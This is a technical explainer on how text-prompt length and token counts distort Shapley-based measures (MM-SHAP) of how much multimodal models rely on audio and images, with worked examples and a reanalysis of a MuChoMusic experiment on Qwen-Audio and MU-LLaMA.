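# How the length of the text prompt distorts measures of how much multimodal models use audio and images

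## What is measured, and how prompt length can interfere

Multimodal language models take an audio clip or an image together with a written prompt and answer in text. Researchers estimate how much a model relies on each kind of input, or modality, by dividing the credit for its answer among the pieces of the input. The result depends on how the model uses the audio or image, but it can also depend on the length of the prompt, because a longer prompt has more pieces that can receive credit.

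Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, tested two audio models on MuChoMusic, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about music tracks. In one item, the model must choose which sound effect occurs in a piece from four options: syncopated rhythms, a bell, a solo piano and a trumpet fanfare. The model receives the audio clip and a text prompt with three parts. The prompt begins with system instructions, which are standing text, here a line telling the model that it is a reliable assistant. Next comes an in-context example, which is a worked question and answer, and then the real question with its options. The example makes the prompt longer even though it belongs to a different question.

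### From clip and prompt to tokens

The model reads text, images and audio as a single sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. For images and audio, many models use an encoder, a separate network that turns each patch of an image or short stretch of sound into a list of numbers that takes one place in the sequence. Other models replace each patch or stretch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so the language model receives images and audio as symbols from a fixed set, as it does text.

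Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model that uses codebooks, turns each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one token, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid, or 1,024 tokens. It uses 40 tokens for each second of audio (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that produces only 6.25 tokens per second. The same 20-second clip therefore takes up 800 tokens in Apertus 1.5 and 125 in Qwen3.5-Omni. The number of tokens a modality occupies is an engineering choice, and by itself it does not show how much the modality matters to the answer.

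### Why accuracy without the audio is not enough

Developers want to know whether a model uses the audio or images it is given, because models can do surprisingly well without them. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, give the example of a model that is shown a banana of another colour and still answers "yellow". The six audio models in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) judged emotion best when the words alone revealed it, and much less well from the sound of a voice. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025 about images that were never supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for diagnoses from missing skin photographs and heart traces, melanoma and heart attack were among its common answers,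 so a user whose upload had failed might receive a serious diagnosis and never find out that the image was missing.

The obvious test is to remove the audio or image and see how far accuracy falls. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, did this with eight audio models on three benchmarks and found that the models kept 60–72% of their accuracy without audio. One of their examples asks for the source of the "moo" sound, which can be answered from the text alone. The percentages somewhat overstate how much the text helps, because guessing also earns points. On the benchmark MMAU, the models averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without, where chance is 25%, so they still kept about 45% of their gain over guessing. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports that, on two benchmarks, text-only language models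 even outscored Qwen-Audio-Chat, one of the two models that Morais and Fuentes studied.

Removal tests are good at showing that a benchmark is answerable from its text. They are less good at showing what a model relied on when it had both inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, write the usual measure of an image's importance as

$$V = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{image}, \text{text}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\varnothing, \text{text}),$$

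the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it. On a single question, $V$ is 1 only if the model is right with the image and wrong without it. The same holds for audio, and the models that Foo and colleagues tested were in that position on only 22–30% of items, depending on the benchmark. On another 26–40% they were right both ways. The difference is then zero, although a model that had the clip may have gone by the clip, by the text or by both. It is zero again when the model is wrong both ways, and that includes the case where it heard the bell perfectly well and drew the wrong conclusion.

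There is some evidence that a model can use audio in ways an accuracy test misses. Earlier experiments on MuChoMusic replaced the audio with noise or silence and hardly changed the models' accuracy. Yet when Morais and Fuentes traced Qwen-Audio's word "bell" back to the input, much of the contribution attributed to the audio came from the section where the bell sounds. They saw the same pattern in their other questions about a single sound event. They found only 13 such questions, partly by searching for keywords, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

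For some tasks, the subtraction is meaningless. Suppose the task is to decide whether a caption matches a picture, and the caption mentions a cat but the picture shows a dog. A model that compares them properly outputs a mismatch. It also outputs a mismatch when the picture is deleted, so $V = 0$ even though the model used both. Where the subtraction is well defined, the result may still reflect the task more than the model. LXMERT, an older image-and-text model that Parcalabescu and Frank tested, scored 31% on visual questions with the image deleted and 8% with the text deleted, about what one would expect when the question reveals the kind of answer wanted.

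The result also depends on how researchers remove the input. Foo and colleagues left the audio out entirely, rather than replacing it with silence, because silence can disturb a model's output. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, add that the measured effect of removing an input reflects both the lost evidence and how much the model compensates by relying more on the remaining inputs. The prompt's wording also matters, since Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy without images dropped markedly when they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

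### Masking and the Shapley value

A finer approach, masking, replaces parts of the input with a filler meant to be neutral and leaves the rest in place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that a filler is needed because most models cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input. Morais and Fuentes set short stretches of the waveform to zero and swap text tokens for a placeholder. They first let the model answer with nothing masked, then record how its raw scores for the tokens of that answer change as parts of the input are masked. This does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so wrong answers are as easy to study as right ones. The choice of filler is still a problem, because a silenced stretch of music may not be neutral to the model.

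Masking one piece at a time would mislead. If the question contains the word "moo" and the clip contains the sound, the model can lose either one and still answer "cow", so each would look worthless. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by trying each piece in every possible company. The pieces are the players, and each player is masked or kept as a whole. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ the model's score when only the players in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

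$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what player $i$ adds to the set $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, which happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. So $\phi_i$ is what player $i$ adds on average over all orders of arrival.

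The sum is easy to do by hand with two players. In this invented example, the players are the whole clip and the whole text, and the score is the probability of answering "bell". The score is 0.25 with both masked, 0.35 with the clip alone, 0.55 with the text alone and 0.85 with both. With $n = 2$, both weights are ½, one for each order in which the players can be added.

| Order of arrival | Clip adds | Text adds |
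|---|---|---|
| Clip, then text | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 |
| Text, then clip | 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The clip adds three times as much when the text is present, because the text indicates which sounds are relevant. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that isolate this joint effect, which here is 0.85 − 0.35 − 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.20. The Shapley value splits it evenly, so the clip receives 0.10 for its effect alone plus 0.10 for its half of the joint effect, and the text receives 0.30 plus 0.10. Using an even split to describe reliance is a matter of convention.

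The Shapley value is the only division of credit with all four of these properties:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the score with everything present minus the score with everything masked (0.20 + 0.40 = 0.85 − 0.25).
- *Symmetry*: two players that add the same amount to every set of other players receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: a player that never changes the score receives zero.
- *Additivity*: if the score is a sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two.

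The dummy property is visible in real clips. On the demonstration page for *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais notes that silent regions of a recording receive no credit. This is expected when the mask is also silence, because masking a silent region doesn't change it.

The formula differs across papers. Parcalabescu and Frank omit a factor of $1/n$, which inflates every value equally and leaves the proportions between them unchanged. Morais and Fuentes have $(n-|S|)!$ in place of $(n-|S|-1)!$, which would give too much weight to small sets. Their numbers come from a standard software library that averages over random orders, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. Such sampling is unavoidable because an exact calculation for $n$ players needs the model's score on $2^n$ different inputs, which is more than a million for 20 players.

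### The attribution share and its confound

To get from single pieces to modalities, researchers add up the values. The attribution share of audio is

$$\text{audio share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{audio}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in \text{audio}} |\phi_i| + \sum_{i \in \text{text}} |\phi_i|},$$

and the text share is the remainder. In the worked example the audio share is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. The vertical bars drop the signs, because a piece of audio that pushes the model away from its answer is also a piece that the model uses. Dropping them has a price. The sums in the share no longer have to add up to the total change in the score, so the efficiency property no longer ties them down. Nor do the four properties settle how to cut the input into players in the first place. They guarantee a fair division among whichever players the researcher has chosen.

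Two prompts that ask the same thing about the same clip may yield different audio shares if one is longer than the other. When Morais and Fuentes put MuChoMusic questions to their models with and without the in-context example, the average audio shares differed by two or three percentage points. The extra text may have changed how much the models relied on the audio, but prompt length is a confound here, because it varies together with that reliance and can alter the measurement by itself.

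The share could have moved in two ways. One is a counting effect, in which the number of players changes the share even though the model relies on the same things as before. For example, suppose the researcher leaves the prompt alone and cuts the clip into 100 pieces instead of 50. The unmasked input and the model's answer stay the same, so any change in the audio share, apart from sampling noise, comes from the cutting.

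The other possibility is that the longer prompt actually changes how much the model relies on the audio. Suppose the shorter prompt asks which animal is making the sound, and the longer one asks which animal is making the "moo" sound. The longer prompt reveals the answer, so the model needs the clip less, and a lower audio share would correctly reflect that. Extra text might also increase reliance on the audio, for example if an in-context example makes it clearer that the task requires the recording.

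An in-context example can add text tokens, which may become players, and also give the model new content to process. The share is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of a difference came from each effect.

Some families of measures are more exposed to the counting effect than others. Token-level Shapley measures, such as MM-SHAP, mask small pieces of each modality and add up the pieces' absolute Shapley values, as described above. Attention measures, such as the indices in *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), use no masking and compare how much weight the model's internal attention gives to text tokens and to the rest. Two-player measures, such as that of Hasić and colleagues, replace each modality as a whole, so the number of tokens does not enter the calculation.

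## Why the number of tokens enters the attribution share

MM-SHAP divides the input into parts, called players, estimates how much each one matters and adds up the results by modality. The number of players can affect the outcome at each stage. Parcalabescu and Frank designed the measure for encoders, here meaning models that take an image and a text and return a single score, such as the probability that a caption matches a picture.

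### The procedure

For one image and one text, the steps are:

1. *Cut.* Each text token is one player, and so is each rectangular patch of the image.
2. *Mask.* Choose a set of players to keep, known as a coalition. Replace all other text tokens with a placeholder, set the pixels of all other patches to zero, run the model and record its score.
3. *Estimate.* Do this for 2*p* + 1 randomly chosen coalitions, where *p* is the number of players, and estimate each player's Shapley value from the changes in the score.
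4. *Form the ratio.* Take absolute values, add them up by modality and calculate the attribution shares. T-SHAP is the text share and V-SHAP the image share.

For captions as long as those in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, *p* is around 40, so the researchers run about 81 of the roughly one trillion possible coalitions. That is just enough to unmask the players one at a time and then mask them again one at a time, which would give two measured differences per player. Morais and Fuentes go through the players in ten random orders.

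The number of image players does not depend on how many tokens the model makes from the image. Parcalabescu and Frank black out patches of the image before the model processes it, so that no information about a masked patch can leak into its neighbours. The model then divides the altered image as usual. A model that turns an image into 1,024 tokens may therefore have only 16 image players.

Most current models are decoders, which write their answer one token at a time. Each input token then has a separate Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for every output token $t$, and these values can differ widely in size from one output token to the next. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, therefore normalise the values for each output token and average over all $T$ of them:

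$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t.$$

Only then do they take absolute values, sum them by modality and form the ratio. After normalisation, every output token has the same weight, including tokens whose probability hardly depends on the input. For those tokens, the ratios may consist largely of estimation error.

Averaging before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The audio contributes +0.5 to the first and −0.5 to the second, while the text contributes +0.5 to both. The audio's average is zero, so its share is 0%. Morais and Fuentes instead take the absolute value for each output token and then add them up. By their method, the audio and the text each total 1, so the audio share is 50%. They also skip the normalisation, so output tokens whose raw scores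 move more count for more. Two papers that report MM-SHAP can therefore measure slightly different things.

### The matching rule

Text reaches the model already divided into tokens, but an image or a sound clip has no natural division into pieces, so the researcher has to choose how many to use. Parcalabescu and Frank base the number on the length of the text, using more and smaller patches when the text is longer. Most of the captions they gave to encoders led to 16 patches, while the longer prompts they gave to decoders usually led to 36. They write in the decoder paper that the purpose is to ensure a "fair payout" to the two kinds of input.

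They also use the rule to defend the finding that their decoders relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it. They argue that the greater length of the explanations cannot have caused this difference, because the rule keeps text and image similar in length.

Morais and Fuentes apply the same rule to sound. They divide the clip into as many windows as there are text tokens, so a 10-second clip with 100 text tokens gives windows of about 100 milliseconds.

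The rule addresses a real problem. Looking first at what happens when the two sides are not matched helps show how far the rule solves it. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

### Splitting

Suppose a model produces its answer only if it has every piece of the input, so the score is 1 with all $n$ players present and 0 otherwise. When the players are added one at a time, the last one changes the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. Each player is last in equally many orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/n$.

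With one audio piece and one text piece, each modality gets 50%. Now cut the same text into three tokens and suppose the model needs all of them. There are four players, each worth 25%, and the text share is 75%. The model, the clip and the words are exactly as before. In general the audio share in such a case is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_A + n_T},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of audio and text players. With 16 audio pieces and 64 text tokens it would be 20%.

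This happens with exact Shapley values that are all positive, so neither sampling nor taking absolute values causes it. The symmetry property applies to players, not to modalities, and here the text has three players and the audio has one.

This effect is well known in game theory. In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) consider a game in which all $n$ players must cooperate to produce any value. A group of $c$ players is worth $1/(n-c+1)$ if it acts as a single player, but its members' separate values add up to $c/n$. For three text tokens out of four players, these values are 1/2 and 3/4. They compare this to a parliament where a bill needs every party's vote, so all parties have equal power however many seats they hold.

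Cutting a modality more finely can also reduce its share. Suppose the model can answer only if it has the clip and at least one of three text tokens, any of which is enough to identify what to listen for. The clip then completes the answer whenever it arrives after at least one text token, which happens in three quarters of the orders. The audio share is therefore 75% and the text share 25%, whereas each would be 50% if the text were a single player.

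Flores and colleagues cite a general result that covers both cases. Merging two players lowers their joint value if the presence of the others makes the two more complementary, and raises it if the presence of the others makes them less so. In the first example, the text tokens are worth something together only when the audio is present. In the second, the audio makes them substitutes for one another. Splitting can also raise or lower a voter's power in elections where voters have different numbers of votes. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) shows that a voter who divides their votes between two identities can at most double their total on a common index of power, and may lose much of it.

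Splitting a group does no harm when its members' values add up to the value of the group as a single player. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that this happens if the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need the second condition because their method fills gaps in the input with values that are likely given the remaining features. With a fixed filler such as silence or black pixels, the first condition is enough.

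So the number of tokens matters only if the words interact with the audio, however much they interact with one another. A model that answers questions about a recording has to combine the question with the recording, so the condition that words and audio don't interact is least likely to hold for the tasks where researchers most want to know what the model relied on.

A group can also be valued in ways other than adding up its members' values. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object that the sum ignores how the members depend on each other, and that merging them ignores what goes on inside the group. They propose removing the members one at a time and adding up the value each has when it is removed. In the example with one audio piece and three text tokens, the first text token removed is worth 1/4,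 and after that the other two are worth nothing. The text as a whole is then worth 1/4, the same as the audio, so the shares are equal again. Their paper is about games in general, and finding out how such a measure behaves on a multimodal model would take further work.

### Cancellation

Taking absolute values creates a separate problem because positive and negative values from different pieces of the text no longer cancel. Suppose the audio has a Shapley value of +4 and the text, as one player, has +2. The audio share is 4/6, or 67%. If the text is instead split into two players worth +5 and −3, their sum is still +2, but their absolute values add up to 8, and the audio share falls to 4/12, or 33%.

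Words in the same text fairly often have opposing effects. Parcalabescu and Frank show one of their models a photograph of a hand with a phone and a caption that wrongly mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" lowers the model's estimate of how likely the caption is to match the photograph, while other words raise it. Sound can also have opposing effects. In MU-LLaMA, one of the two models that Morais and Fuentes studied, the negative contributions were as strong as the positive ones.

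Cancellation does not depend on any interaction between the pieces. It can occur in an additive game, where each piece adds the same amount whatever else is present. In such a game the direction is predictable, because for any two values

$$|a + b| \le |a| + |b|.$$

Finer cutting can therefore increase a modality's sum of absolute values but never reduce it. If all the pieces have the same sign, the sum does not change. For example, +2 still contributes 2 when cut into two pieces of +1 or four of +0.5. So token counts do not matter when the game is additive and all the pieces of a modality have the same sign.

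The finer measurement is arguably better, but only if the researcher cuts both modalities finely enough to separate their opposing parts. The model did respond to both pieces of text, and ignoring the sign is meant to count both responses. Text tokens are roughly words, but a window of sound can contain both a bell that supports the answer and a piano note that counts against it. The two then partly cancel before the researcher takes an absolute value, so the audio seems to matter less than it would with shorter windows.

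### Sampling error

The Shapley values so far have been exact, but in practice researchers estimate them from a small sample of coalitions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that estimates from random orders are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Any single estimate will still be somewhat off. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) gives the variance of an estimate from $m$ samples as $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the player's effect varies from one coalition to another. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples.

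Taking the absolute value of an unbiased estimate makes it biased. Suppose a token's true value is zero, and two estimates come out at +0.01 and −0.01. Their average is zero, but the average of their absolute values is 0.01. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute value for such a token is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s.$$

This is small for one token, but it adds up. For example, a prompt might have a few important words whose absolute values sum to 2, along with 200 weak tokens whose true values are close to zero. If the audio pieces also sum to 2, the exact shares are 50% each. With a standard error of 0.01 for each weak token, each one adds about 0.008 to the text sum, or about 1.6 in total. The text sum rises to 3.6 while the audio sum stays at 2, so the audio share drops to 36%.

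The problem mostly affects weak tokens, whose true values are close to zero. When a true value is far from zero, the estimate nearly always has the right sign, so overestimates and underestimates cancel.

| True value | Average absolute value of the estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 *s* | 0.80 *s* |
| 1 *s* | 1.17 *s* | 0.17 *s* |
| 2 *s* | 2.02 *s* | 0.02 *s* |

Long prompts are likely to contain many weak tokens, such as articles, punctuation and implausible answer options. A similar pattern occurs in models of tabular data. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) warns that groups with more features may often receive higher importance scores and may contain more noise features.

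If a token has no effect in any coalition, its estimate is exactly zero however few coalitions the researcher runs, because every measured difference is zero. The problem comes from weak tokens that raise the score in some coalitions and lower it in others, since their effects average out over all coalitions but not over a small sample. Tokens with no effect at all are probably rare in a neural network, where masking even a comma tends to shift the raw scores a little.

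Running ten times as many coalitions lowers the standard error in the example from 0.01 to about 0.003, so the weak tokens add 0.5 instead of 1.6 and the audio share recovers to 44%. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many for the individual examples they display, but doing so for a whole dataset takes a lot of computing time. On one family of decoders, a related measure that needs Shapley values for both an answer and its explanation took about 25 minutes per example. With ten times as many coalitions, it would take more than four hours per example.

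A longer prompt does not make the values more accurate. The number of coalitions, 2*p* + 1, grows linearly with the number of players, so the number of measured differences per player stays about the same while more players contribute an error.

Switching to another estimator would not remove the bias either. KernelSHAP, a common alternative, fits the Shapley values by regression. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) tested it over 250 runs on a prediction from census data and found that its error was almost entirely variance rather than bias. It also had less variance than the unbiased version it was compared with, so it might shrink the excess, but taking the absolute value would still turn the remaining variance into bias.

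### What the matching rule repairs

In the splitting example, the matching rule works as its designers intended. If the text has three tokens, the researcher cuts the audio into three pieces. If the model needs all six inputs, each is worth 1/6, and the text and audio shares return to 50% each.

Tokens that have no effect on the model can still make it look as though the model relies more on audio. If three such tokens are added to the three that the model needs, the rule requires six audio pieces. If the model needs all six pieces, nine players matter, six of them audio, and the audio share rises from 50% to 67%.

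The inert tokens affect the result only because the researcher uses their number to decide how to cut the audio. Without that rule, they would have no effect, because the Shapley value has a property that Kępczyński and Skibski call Null Player Out. Under this property, adding or removing a player that never changes the score leaves every other player's value unchanged.

Text and audio can also get unequal shares when they have the same number of pieces, if those pieces combine in different ways. Suppose the model needs all three text tokens, but the bell rings throughout the clip, so any one piece of audio is enough. The audio gets the credit only if its first piece arrives after all three text tokens. With three audio pieces, that happens in one order out of 20, so the audio share is 5%. Adding three inert tokens to the text and using six audio pieces keeps the numbers equal, but it then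 happens in only one order out of 84. If text and audio were each treated as a single player, they would still get 50% each.

| What the model needs | Text tokens | Audio pieces | Audio share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the text and all the audio | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| All the text and all the audio | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| The same, with 3 inert text tokens added | 6 | 6 | 67% |
| All the text and any one piece of audio | 3 | 3 | 5% |
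| The same, with 3 inert text tokens added | 6 | 6 | 1% |

These cases are extreme, and a real model will usually fall somewhere between needing every piece and needing only one, no matter which. But they show that the same padding can raise or lower the audio share, depending on how the sound is spread over the clip.

Under the matching rule, sampling error leaves a 50% share unchanged but moves other shares towards 50%. If there are 200 weak tokens and about as many weak pieces of audio, with errors of the same size, both sums grow by 1.6. A 50% share stays at 50%, which is better than the 36% of the unmatched case. If the true values are 1 for audio and 4 for text, the audio share should be 20%, but the added error makes the split 2.6 to 5.6 and the measured share 32%. An audio share of 80% would similarly fall to 68%. The shift grows with the prompt, because a longer prompt means more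 players on both sides. A text-heavy model tested with a long prompt could therefore look more balanced than it is.

The rule's effect on cancellation is hard to predict. It makes the pieces of audio smaller as the text grows, which may separate sounds with opposite effects and so increase the audio sum. The size of any increase depends on the recording.

The changes in size can be considerable. For a 30-second clip, the rule gives:

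| Text tokens | Audio pieces | Length of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 600 ms |
| 100 | 100 | 300 ms |
| 250 | 250 | 120 ms |

In music at 120 beats per minute, 600 milliseconds is a little more than a beat, and 120 milliseconds is slightly less than a sixteenth note. Silencing 600 milliseconds might remove a whole chord or drum stroke, while silencing 120 milliseconds may only put a click in the middle of a note. Morais and Fuentes warn that the segments may be too short to contain anything perceptually meaningful, and that this complicates comparisons between their experiments.

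The matching rule makes it hard to isolate the effect of prompt length. A researcher who lengthens the prompt also changes how they cut and silence the audio, so the audio part of the measurement changes even though the clip is the same.

### Whether the errors average out over a dataset

Parcalabescu and Frank accept that sampling error makes the score for a single image and caption approximate, but they consider extra coalitions unnecessary for a whole dataset because "approximation fluctuations average out".

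This argument is strong for signed Shapley values. The efficiency property holds even within a single random order, so if one player gets too much credit, the others together get too little by exactly the same amount. Averaging over many examples also reduces the random part of the attribution share, which makes a dataset's mean score vary less.

Averaging over more questions does not reduce the excess that comes from taking absolute values. Consider a weak token with a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.01, measured on 1,000 questions. The average of the signed estimates will be within about 0.0003 of zero. The average of the absolute values will be 0.008, and adding questions will only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise. Repeating the measurement has the same limitation. In the decoder paper, Parcalabescu and Frank report how much their scores varied over three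 runs on two of their datasets. This is a useful check on random scatter, but it would not reveal an excess present in all three runs.

Still, the claim may be roughly right in practice for some of their results. They write that the number of coalitions has very little effect at the level of a dataset. A large excess should make the absolute sums shrink noticeably as the number of coalitions grows, so this is evidence against a large distortion. The evidence is limited because they give no figures for the effect, and because several of the encoders had shares close to 50%, where an equal excess on both sides would cancel out of the ratio with matched numbers of players.

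Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) give the closest published treatment of the bias in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. They study the mean absolute Shapley value, over a population, of a feature such as a patient characteristic that helps to predict a medical outcome. The uncertainty they consider comes from learning the relationship between features and outcome from limited data, not from sampling coalitions. They show that averaging the magnitudes of estimated values leaves a bias too large for valid confidence intervals, unless the estimates are more accurate than is generally possible.

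The absolute value is especially difficult because it has a sharp corner at zero. One could avoid the corner by assuming that no true value is close to zero, but Whitehouse and colleagues reject this as unrealistic, since a feature may be irrelevant for some people. The same is surely true of many words in a prompt. Their solution has two parts. They add correction terms for the errors in the estimates, and they replace $|x|$ with the smoother function

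$$|x|\tanh(\beta|x|),$$

which is almost the same as $|x|$ for large values but much smaller near zero. With $\beta = 100$, a value of 0.05 stays at 0.05, while 0.001 shrinks to 0.0001. As the amount of data grows, they increase $\beta$, so that the smooth function approaches the true absolute value.

The correction terms are specific to learning from data, so the method cannot be applied to MM-SHAP without changes. An easier check is to recompute the scores for a few dozen examples with several times as many coalitions. If the text and audio sums both stay about the same, sampling error is probably not inflating them much. The check should compare the sums as well as the share, because inflating both sums by the same amount can leave a share near 50% unchanged. The check would not detect splitting or cancellation, which remain even when the Shapley values are exact.

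## The experiment that removed the in-context example

Morais and Fuentes tested the effect of prompt length directly. They gave two audio models the same multiple-choice questions with and without the in-context example, and compared the audio shares.

### The two set-ups

The questions come from the benchmark *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024). A language model turned written descriptions of music into questions, and 222 paid participants listened to the tracks and checked the answers. Of the 1,187 questions, 858 use 10-second snippets from MusicCaps, a collection whose tracks professional musicians described. The rest use two-minute clips. Morais and Fuentes used only the MusicCaps questions, because Qwen-Audio focuses on the first 30 seconds of a recording while MU-LLaMA processes all of it.

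Both models date from 2023 and combine a language model with an audio encoder. Qwen-Audio uses the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser, and MU-LLaMA uses MERT, which was made for music. Some of MU-LLaMA's training questions came from MusicCaps, so its training data may include some of the test tracks.

The experiment used their version of MM-SHAP, with the matching rule and ten random orders. This method replaces masked text with a special mask token, a convention from models that learn by filling in missing words. Qwen-Audio and MU-LLaMA generate text from left to right, so the token may act as an odd word in the input rather than a neutral placeholder. The system instructions stayed in place throughout.

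| Model | Prompt | Audio share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MU-LLaMA | With example | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.30 |
| MU-LLaMA | Without example | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-Audio | With example | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-Audio | Without example | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.47 |

In both models, the audio share was slightly higher with the longer prompt. It should have been lower if extra text tokens simply shifted credit from the audio to the text.

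### Whether the differences are real

Morais and Fuentes do not define the ± and report no significance test. The ±0.02 cannot be the standard error of an average over 858 questions, because the shares for individual questions would then need a standard deviation of 0.02 × √858, or about 0.59. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.23 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.42.

The table below gives the size of each difference in standard errors under the remaining readings, treating the two set-ups as independent samples.

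| Meaning of ±0.02 | MU-LLaMA, 0.03 | Qwen-Audio, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across questions | 31 | 21 |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The standard deviation is the much more likely reading, since a confidence interval that wide would mean that the shares for single questions were scattered over most of the range from 0 to 1. If it is a standard deviation, chance in the choice of questions can't explain the differences. Rounding doesn't change this, because the smallest gap the printed figures allow for Qwen-Audio is one percentage point, or about eight standard errors. A better check would subtract the two shares question by question, which should be feasible because the code is public.

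A standard deviation of 0.02 would also be remarkably small, because it would put Qwen-Audio's audio share between about 0.17 and 0.27 for nearly every question, whether the question was about a sound effect, the mood or the tempo. Morais and Fuentes found no trend when they compared correct with incorrect answers, and no significant effect of the kind of musical knowledge a question tests. This may be because the share mostly reflects how strongly each model's raw scores change with silence and mask tokens in general, and only slightly reflects what is needed to answer a particular question.

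The accuracy differences are weaker evidence. Removing the example produced a net gain of about 17 correct answers for MU-LLaMA and 26 for Qwen-Audio. If the two set-ups are treated as independent samples, these gains are only 0.9 and 1.2 standard errors. But both set-ups use the same questions, so the proper test depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. A net gain of 26 would be fairly convincing if 100 answers had changed, but not if 300 had.

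Weck and colleagues had instead found that one example worked best overall, although it helped only some models and further examples brought no consistent gain. With one example, they measured Qwen-Audio's accuracy on all the questions at 51.4%, compared with 44% in the later experiment. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) also got lower scores than the published ones when they reran audio models on this benchmark, which they attribute to the settings for generating text. Such details can therefore easily produce differences of two or three points in accuracy.

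### What else changed with the length

Removing the in-context example shortens the prompt, but it also removes the example's content. In MuChoMusic the example is text only, so the model is given a worked question about music without the recording. It could learn the answer format from this, or even that answering does not require a recording.

Evidence from newer models suggests that the in-context example more likely taught models the answer format than the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that audio models largely failed to work out a task from examples that included audio when no other text explained it. For most tasks and models, adding more examples did not make up for the missing explanation. MuChoMusic's questions already explain the task, so models have less to learn from an example.

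The format of the answer affects the measured audio share, because Morais and Fuentes add up the contributions to every word of the answer. When Qwen-Audio was asked the bell question without the example, it replied with a full sentence that repeated most of the question before naming the bell. Most of those words follow from the text of the question. If the example leads the model to reply with just a letter and an option, the answer has fewer words that depend only on the text, and the audio share could rise even though the model relies on the audio no more than before. This would fit the direction of their result, but they do not report how long the answers were in each set-up.

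The in-context example also affects the length of the audio windows. The bell question with its options is roughly 50 text tokens, so the matching rule gives windows of about 200 milliseconds for a 10-second clip. An example of the same length would double the number of tokens and halve the windows to 100 milliseconds, which is the complication that Morais and Fuentes warn about. It is unclear whether the example was masked or held fixed, which determines which tokens count as players.

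### Could counting alone explain the direction?

Not all of the counting effects under the matching rule lower the audio share, so they are compatible with a slightly higher share when the prompt is longer. The explanation below is a hypothesis that the published figures can't confirm or rule out, and it assumes that the example added players.

Sampling error pulls shares towards 50% when both modalities have the same number of pieces, and both models' shares moved in that direction. For Qwen-Audio, a small error would be enough to raise the audio share from 21% to 23%. Suppose the absolute values with the short prompt add up to 21 for audio and 79 for text. If sampling error from the extra pieces adds 3.7 to each total, audio has 24.7 out of 107.4, or 23%.

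The same explanation fails for MU-LLaMA. If both sides grow by the same amount from 47 and 53, the smaller share can approach 50% but never reach it. Even if the share rose only from 47.5% to 49.5% before rounding, each side would have to grow by 200, twice the original combined total.

Cancellation is a more plausible explanation for MU-LLaMA. The model's negative contributions from audio were as strong as its positive ones, so shorter windows could separate sounds with opposite effects and increase the sum of the audio contributions' absolute values. The longer prompt would have to raise this sum by about 13% relative to the text's to move the audio share from 47% to 50%.

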